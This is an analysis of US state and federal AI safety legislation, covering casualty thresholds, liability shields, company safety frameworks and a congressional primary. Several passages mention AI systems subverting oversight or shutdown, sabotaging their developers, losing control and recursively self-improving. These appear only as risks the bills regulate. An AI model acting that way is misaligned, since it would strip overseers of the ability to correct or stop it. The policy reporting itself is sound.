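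A direct test would give every respondent the same bill, with the same duties and fines, and change only the danger it is meant to prevent. One group would read about mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and the other about human extinction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference in support, the researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group. They could also ask whether the bill's author seems sensible, since the drafters presumably feared looking like cranks. The experiment couldn't show how a governor or a chief executive would react.

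### Headlines and press releases

The thresholds rarely reached the headlines, but SB 1047's legal definition still gave reporters an alarming term, even though it described a more concrete harm than extinction. Pluribus News, which covers state legislatures, wrote in 2024 that the bill aimed to stop models from "going rogue and unleashing mass casualty events". "Going rogue" was the outlet's phrase, but "mass casualties" came from the definition.

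Coverage of SB 53 was drier than coverage of SB 1047 had been. Pluribus News ran its report under the headline *AI safety legislation approved in California* and wrote of "catastrophic harms". Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025) mentioned disclosure in the headline and "catastrophic risks like weapons development" only in the text. A year earlier, Reason had called SB 1047 "doomsday-driven", and Ars Technica had written of a move from sci-fi to state law. The contrast suggests that editors were responding to what each bill did, since a law that makes companies publish documents is easy to describe as a disclosure law, whatever disaster the documents are about.

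In New York, Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks* listed the threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion among its key points, alongside the 72-hour reporting deadline, where it read like another regulatory detail. The article compared the bill's approach to the rules for power plants and pharmaceuticals, and it quoted Gounardes asking on the Senate floor whether anyone would let a child ride in a car without a seatbelt or airbags. This is probably the best example of the coverage the drafters would have wanted. A few headlines can't establish a general pattern, however, and Reason and Ars Technica were more hostile to this kind of regulation than the outlets that covered SB 53 routinely.

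Politicians differed in how they presented the bills. New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* warned that AI in the wrong hands "poses catastrophic risks to humanity". The bill had just passed 58–1, and Gounardes evidently saw little political danger in a phrase so close to existential risk. California's governor was more careful. Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) put the industry in its headline and opened with "commonsense guardrails", innovation and public trust.

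### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores ran for Congress in 2026 in New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. The main outside group opposing him was Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Its funders include a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It began opposing Bores in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and he was the only candidate it had opposed by the primary.

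A casualty threshold didn't protect Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, from industry opposition. Bores said the group Leading the Future wanted "to make an example of me". Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* compares the strategy with that of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024, partly as a warning to other politicians. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead.

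Its advertisements concentrated instead on Bores's ties to Palantir and rival AI groups. *How Palantir and AI money is shaping the midterms* (Wright, 2026) described one that attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). "ICE is powered by Bores' tech," the narrator said. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its ICE contract, and that the company's co-founder was helping to pay for the attack. Other advertisements criticised him for receiving donations from Palantir employees and support from rival AI groups.

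The group could have told voters that Bores was a doomer who had written science fiction into law. It apparently judged that immigration raids would anger Manhattan Democrats more. That may mean the RAISE Act was hard to ridicule, but campaigns normally use their most damaging material, and these voters may have cared less about any AI bill than about ICE.

Groups that favour AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to help Bores, over twice the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. More than $13 million of that came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, which belongs to a network that Anthropic funds indirectly. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and Anthropic investor, funded another group that spent $3.3 million.

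Bores lost the primary on June 23. CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) projected Lasher as the winner, with about 39 percent to Bores's 35 after 87 percent of the votes were counted. Lasher had started as the favourite. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman and Lasher's mentor, endorsed him, as did Governor Hochul, who had signed the RAISE Act. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him, more than Leading the Future spent.

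Prices on Kalshi, a prediction market, put Bores's chance of winning at 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent on the eve of the vote. Lasher's rose too, from 61 to 68 percent. The other candidates' combined chance fell from 29 percent in November to almost nothing by June, so part of Bores's gain came from a narrowing field. The attacks also brought him national publicity, and nobody knows how he would have done without them.

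The result is also a poor test of the thresholds because they don't seem to have been an issue in the race. Bores campaigned on much more than the RAISE Act, including independent safety tests, a possible kill switch and payments to people who lose work to AI. In *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, Nichols (2026) described the race as a fight over how technology will change work, life and society. Lasher also promised to regulate the industry, so voters weren't choosing between a candidate who feared AI and one who didn't. He backed a national moratorium on data centre construction and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either big AI company on "our kids, our jobs, our environment".

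### Too many changes at once

Several things besides the wording changed between the veto in 2024 and the signature in 2025, so the wording may not explain the different outcome. The duties and fines became lighter. The Center for AI Safety's sister organisation was no longer a sponsor, which gave critics one less link to the extinction statement. Newsom had his expert report, and AI companies were giving stronger warnings about their own models. Trump's revocation of Biden's order also made state action easier to justify to Democrats.

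Any one of these could have helped SB 53, and the comparison covers only two bills and one governor. Neither bill mentioned extinction, so even a perfect comparison would measure the effect of adding a number, not the effect of leaving extinction out.

New York's RAISE Act makes it slightly easier to separate the effect of the wording from that of the duties. The bill reached Hochul with a firm casualty threshold, and she still insisted on changes that removed its ban on dangerous releases and most of its fines. This suggests that a concrete definition is not enough to make strong duties acceptable, as does Anthropic's reversal on SB 1047.

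The concrete wording may still have prevented a loss of support that was never recorded. A bill that named extinction as its target might have lost the backing of a committee chair, or of the ironworkers, before it came to a vote. The 2022 federal act that defines existential risk imposes no duties on companies, so it is evidence only that such language can pass in a law without them. For a state bill with fines, the safest conclusion is that lighter duties had a visible effect on companies and governors, while the effect of the wording is unknown and could have been considerable early on.

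### From "extinction" to "superintelligence"

Strong language also seems to have become less politically risky since 2024. After the veto of SB 1047, Andrew Ng used "superintelligence" as an example of the science fiction behind the bill. By July 2025, Meta had an AI division called Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026.

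However, "superintelligence" can't stand in for "extinction". Zuckerberg used the word for a product people would want, and a government can use it for a race it intends to win. A politician who says it today may be expressing hope, fear or both, which is probably one reason it spread so easily.

A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 is better evidence that fear itself has become more respectable. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Its preamble listed "potential human extinction" among the concerns. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, both signed it. In a survey of 2,000 US adults that the institute published around the same time, 64 percent said superhuman AI shouldn't be developed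 until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, and its survey grouped people who want a delay with people who want a permanent ban.

Signing a statement or the White House accord doesn't expose anyone to a fine. The accord covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Companies have therefore accepted the stronger language in a document with less legal force than SB 53.

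## How companies and other states use the thresholds

SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion took effect on January 1, 2026. By December, no publicly known AI incident had come close to that threshold, but Illinois had copied it into law and two federal proposals had adopted it. Most of these texts use the threshold to define which disasters a developer has to plan for, though an Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have used a similar one to exempt developers from liability.

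### What companies call severe harm

Some AI companies defined large-scale harm before any state did. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published safety policies. These policies describe the dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds one. The table shows the size of harm used in the policies of five large US developers. Anthropic's entry comes from its first policy, and the others come from the versions in force when Newsom signed SB 53.

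| Company | Policy | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage |
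| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | "Severe" harm, with no number |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity, with no number |

Meta's wording is the closest of the five to existential risk. OpenAI's figures, which match the examples in Anthropic's first policy, are the furthest from SB 53's. "Thousands" of people means at least 2,000, or 40 times the statutory figure, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $200 billion, or 200 times the statutory figure. A chemical attack that killed 400 people would be a catastrophe under California law but not severe harm under OpenAI's policy. A company can't avoid the statutory threshold by setting a higher one, because SB 53 requires its published framework to address catastrophic risk as the act defines it.

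The gap matters less than it appears, because companies test for abilities, not body counts. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The same tests would detect that help whether someone might use it to kill 60 people or 60,000. The gap matters more for weapons that rarely kill thousands. A company focused on harm to thousands of people will concentrate on contagious viruses and may do little testing for toxins, although a toxin released in a train station could easily injure 51 people.

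Anthropic dealt with the difference by keeping two documents. In December 2025 it became the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, sabotage by AI models and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older policy as a separate, voluntary document that may differ from what the law requires. This avoids a clash between two definitions but probably also means California can't fine the company for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

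In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk to other lawmakers but set the compute threshold for covered models at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. The duties would apply to developers that met that threshold and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

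An early dispute over SB 53 was about whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The group said the framework called for safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had left them out. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The law's harm threshold had determined what the framework had to cover, but neither side had to show whether the model could kill 50 people.

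Outsiders have few ways to settle an argument like that one. In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It said enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The number in other bills

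The table lists five bills and drafts outside California and New York that use this kind of threshold. Four use it to define the harms developers must prepare for. Illinois's SB 3444 instead uses it to define the harms for which developers are shielded from liability.

| Bill | Dead or seriously injured | Property damage | What the bill attaches to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan HB 4668, introduced 2025 | 100 | $1 billion | Safety protocol and yearly audits |
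| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Safety framework, incident reports and yearly audits |
| Illinois SB 3444, introduced February 2026 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Protection from liability, on conditions |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft, June 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Safety framework, with a three-year bar on state rules about building models |
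| FRONTIER Act, federal bill, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Safety framework, audits, incident reports and emergency orders |

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the other two states' laws. The Illinois emergency management agency will administer the law from January 1, 2027, the day New York's law takes effect.

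Illinois's law adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement begins in 2028 and applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

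An auditor could have examined the kind of claim that The Midas Project made against OpenAI. But Illinois audits companies against their own standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. If a company's framework promises only to monitor customers more closely when a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the company complies by doing that monitoring, which the auditor can confirm.

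The same article describes fierce lobbying against the Illinois bill by technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. That fits a pattern reported in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The most demanding bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law. Copying an existing definition helps keep a bill modest, since a company can use much the same framework in all three states. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls New York's rapid move to California's text an example of the "Sacramento Effect". The copying has also spread the figure of 50 casualties, which its California drafters never publicly justified. All three states now use it, but because the figure was copied, their agreement is not independent evidence that 50 is the right number.

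Utah's HB 286 tried to cover harm to children as well as catastrophic harm. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, wrote the bill. It would have applied to developers above the usual compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that large developers would have had to publish a public safety plan. If they ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach, they would also have needed a child protection plan. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

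A separate duty like this can cover harms that a lower casualty threshold would still miss, such as those from chatbots that encourage self-harm and injure children one at a time. It also partly answers the criticism of SB 1047 that bills about catastrophe ignore people AI is already hurting.

The bill cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died after the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed". Fiefia plans to bring the bill back in the coming session. Keith reported that Fiefia told a panel on December 1 that Congress should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep authority over children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Under that division, the child protection plan in his bill would belong in state law, but the part modelled on California's law would be a matter for Congress.

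### A threshold that removes liability

Bill Cunningham, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 3444 in Illinois on February 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The bill defined critical harm much as the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act had, with a threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. But it used the definition to limit developers' liability, whereas the RAISE Act used it to impose duties on them. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a developer would not have been liable for a critical harm if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Fortune (2026) reported that the protection extended to cases in which a model materially enabled someone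 to create or use a CBRN weapon.

SB 3444 would have excused companies that were negligent rather than reckless. A reckless company knows of a serious risk and ignores it, while a negligent one fails to take the care a sensible company would have taken. Accident victims usually rely on negligence because it is much easier to prove. Suppose a developer forgot to switch its bioweapons filter back on after an update, and an attacker used the model to kill 300 people. The families could ordinarily argue that the developer had been negligent, but under SB 3444 they would have had no claim against it if the lapse was an honest mistake and the company had published its reports.

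The threshold would also have made a larger disaster cheaper for the developer than a smaller one. If a court awarded $5 million for each death, a negligent developer would owe $495 million for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. Bores could defend the RAISE Act's cut-off of 100 because the families of plane-crash victims could still sue whether the number of victims was above or below it. Under Cunningham's bill, the families of 87 victims could have sued, but the families of 110 could not.

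There is a reasonable case for some limit on liability. Developers can't control everyone who uses their models, and one large judgment could bankrupt a company over someone else's crime. The conditions also reward companies for publishing safety reports. The United States has had a similar arrangement for nuclear power since 1957, when the Price-Anderson Act limited what reactor operators would owe after an accident. In return, operators must buy insurance and pay into a shared pool, which together could provide about $16 billion for victims. None of the reports on SB 3444 mentions a similar fund. Without one, victims or taxpayers would bear the cost of a disaster.

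OpenAI's support for SB 3444 surprised some observers. The company had previously focused on opposing bills that might have made AI developers liable, according to a Wired article that *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes at length. Several policy experts told Wired that SB 3444 went further than bills OpenAI had backed before. Anthropic opposed it, and Cesar Fernandez, who works on state policy for the company, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates it a little, since developers would still have been liable for reckless or intentional harm, but victims would find those cases hardest to win.

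SB 3444 was still in the Illinois Senate in April and doesn't appear to have become law. Three months later the state enacted SB 315 instead. The California and New York laws use the threshold to trigger planning requirements, and they leave other legal remedies in place, so the threshold doesn't limit a company's legal responsibility. SB 3444 shows that a legislature could turn it into such a limit with little redrafting, by keeping the numbers and most of the definition and changing their legal consequences.

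### The threshold in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the draft sets its threshold at harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's main definitions largely matched those in the state laws, although its penalties ran as high as $1 million a day.

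In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Safety groups mostly liked the definition but disliked this restriction. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on the states, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but still harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law.

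*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft was then split into 11 bills. The safety rules went into the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on July 23. It keeps California's threshold and single-incident rule but covers more ways a model could contribute to harm. A model's help with a weapon counts if that help "is not publicly available", whether or not it reaches expert level, and the list of weapons includes a "cyber weapon". The final SB 53 leaves out cyberattacks that people direct. The federal bill could cover such an attack if a gang used a model to build the software for it, although the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon.

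The definition doesn't mention extinction, but loss of control is more prominent than in any of the state laws. Developers would have to report any loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, and would also have to report any theft of a model's weights. The Hugging Face breach, which California officials found too minor for SB 53, would almost certainly have had to be reported. An older Senate proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes further. It defines a loss-of-control scenario by the system's behaviour, such as subverting oversight or shutdown, and sets no minimum number of casualties.

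The FRONTIER Act also gives the size of a disaster more weight than the state laws do. Independent verifiers would have to judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. These are developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering both probability and magnitude. A developer therefore couldn't dismiss a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction just because it was unlikely. But it could weigh that chance against equally speculative benefits, such as a cure for cancer, and the bill doesn't specify how to compare them.

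Under the FRONTIER Act, the threshold would also decide, for the first time, when a government could stop a model. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Officials who expected a model to cause at most 30 casualties would need another legal power to act. The threshold would matter far more here than in a planning duty, because a company fighting a suspension would have a strong reason to argue that the toll would fall below it.

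One provision does use the threshold as an upper limit on liability, but for verifiers rather than developers. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over losses from a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct killed or seriously injured someone. Under a literal reading, a careless verifier might be liable after an accident with 40 casualties but immune after one with 60. The drafters may have feared that nobody would audit frontier models without this protection, since one disaster could ruin an auditing firm. But the immunity also weakens verifiers' incentive to check thoroughly for the disasters that audits are meant to prevent.

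In September Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Because the thresholds match, the bill would have changed who enforces the rules and how quickly companies report more than what counts as a catastrophe. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan has since proposed "floor preemption", on November 19, under which federal law would override only weaker state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosures on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who hadn't agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January.

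A floor would let states choose a lower threshold, but someone would have to decide which laws are stronger. Broadband Breakfast raised this question before the December panel. A state that cut the casualty figure from 50 to 10 would be more protective on that point. But if the same law gave companies 30 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, a court might have to either compare each provision separately or weigh the law as a whole. Trahan had not released the text that would determine which approach applied.
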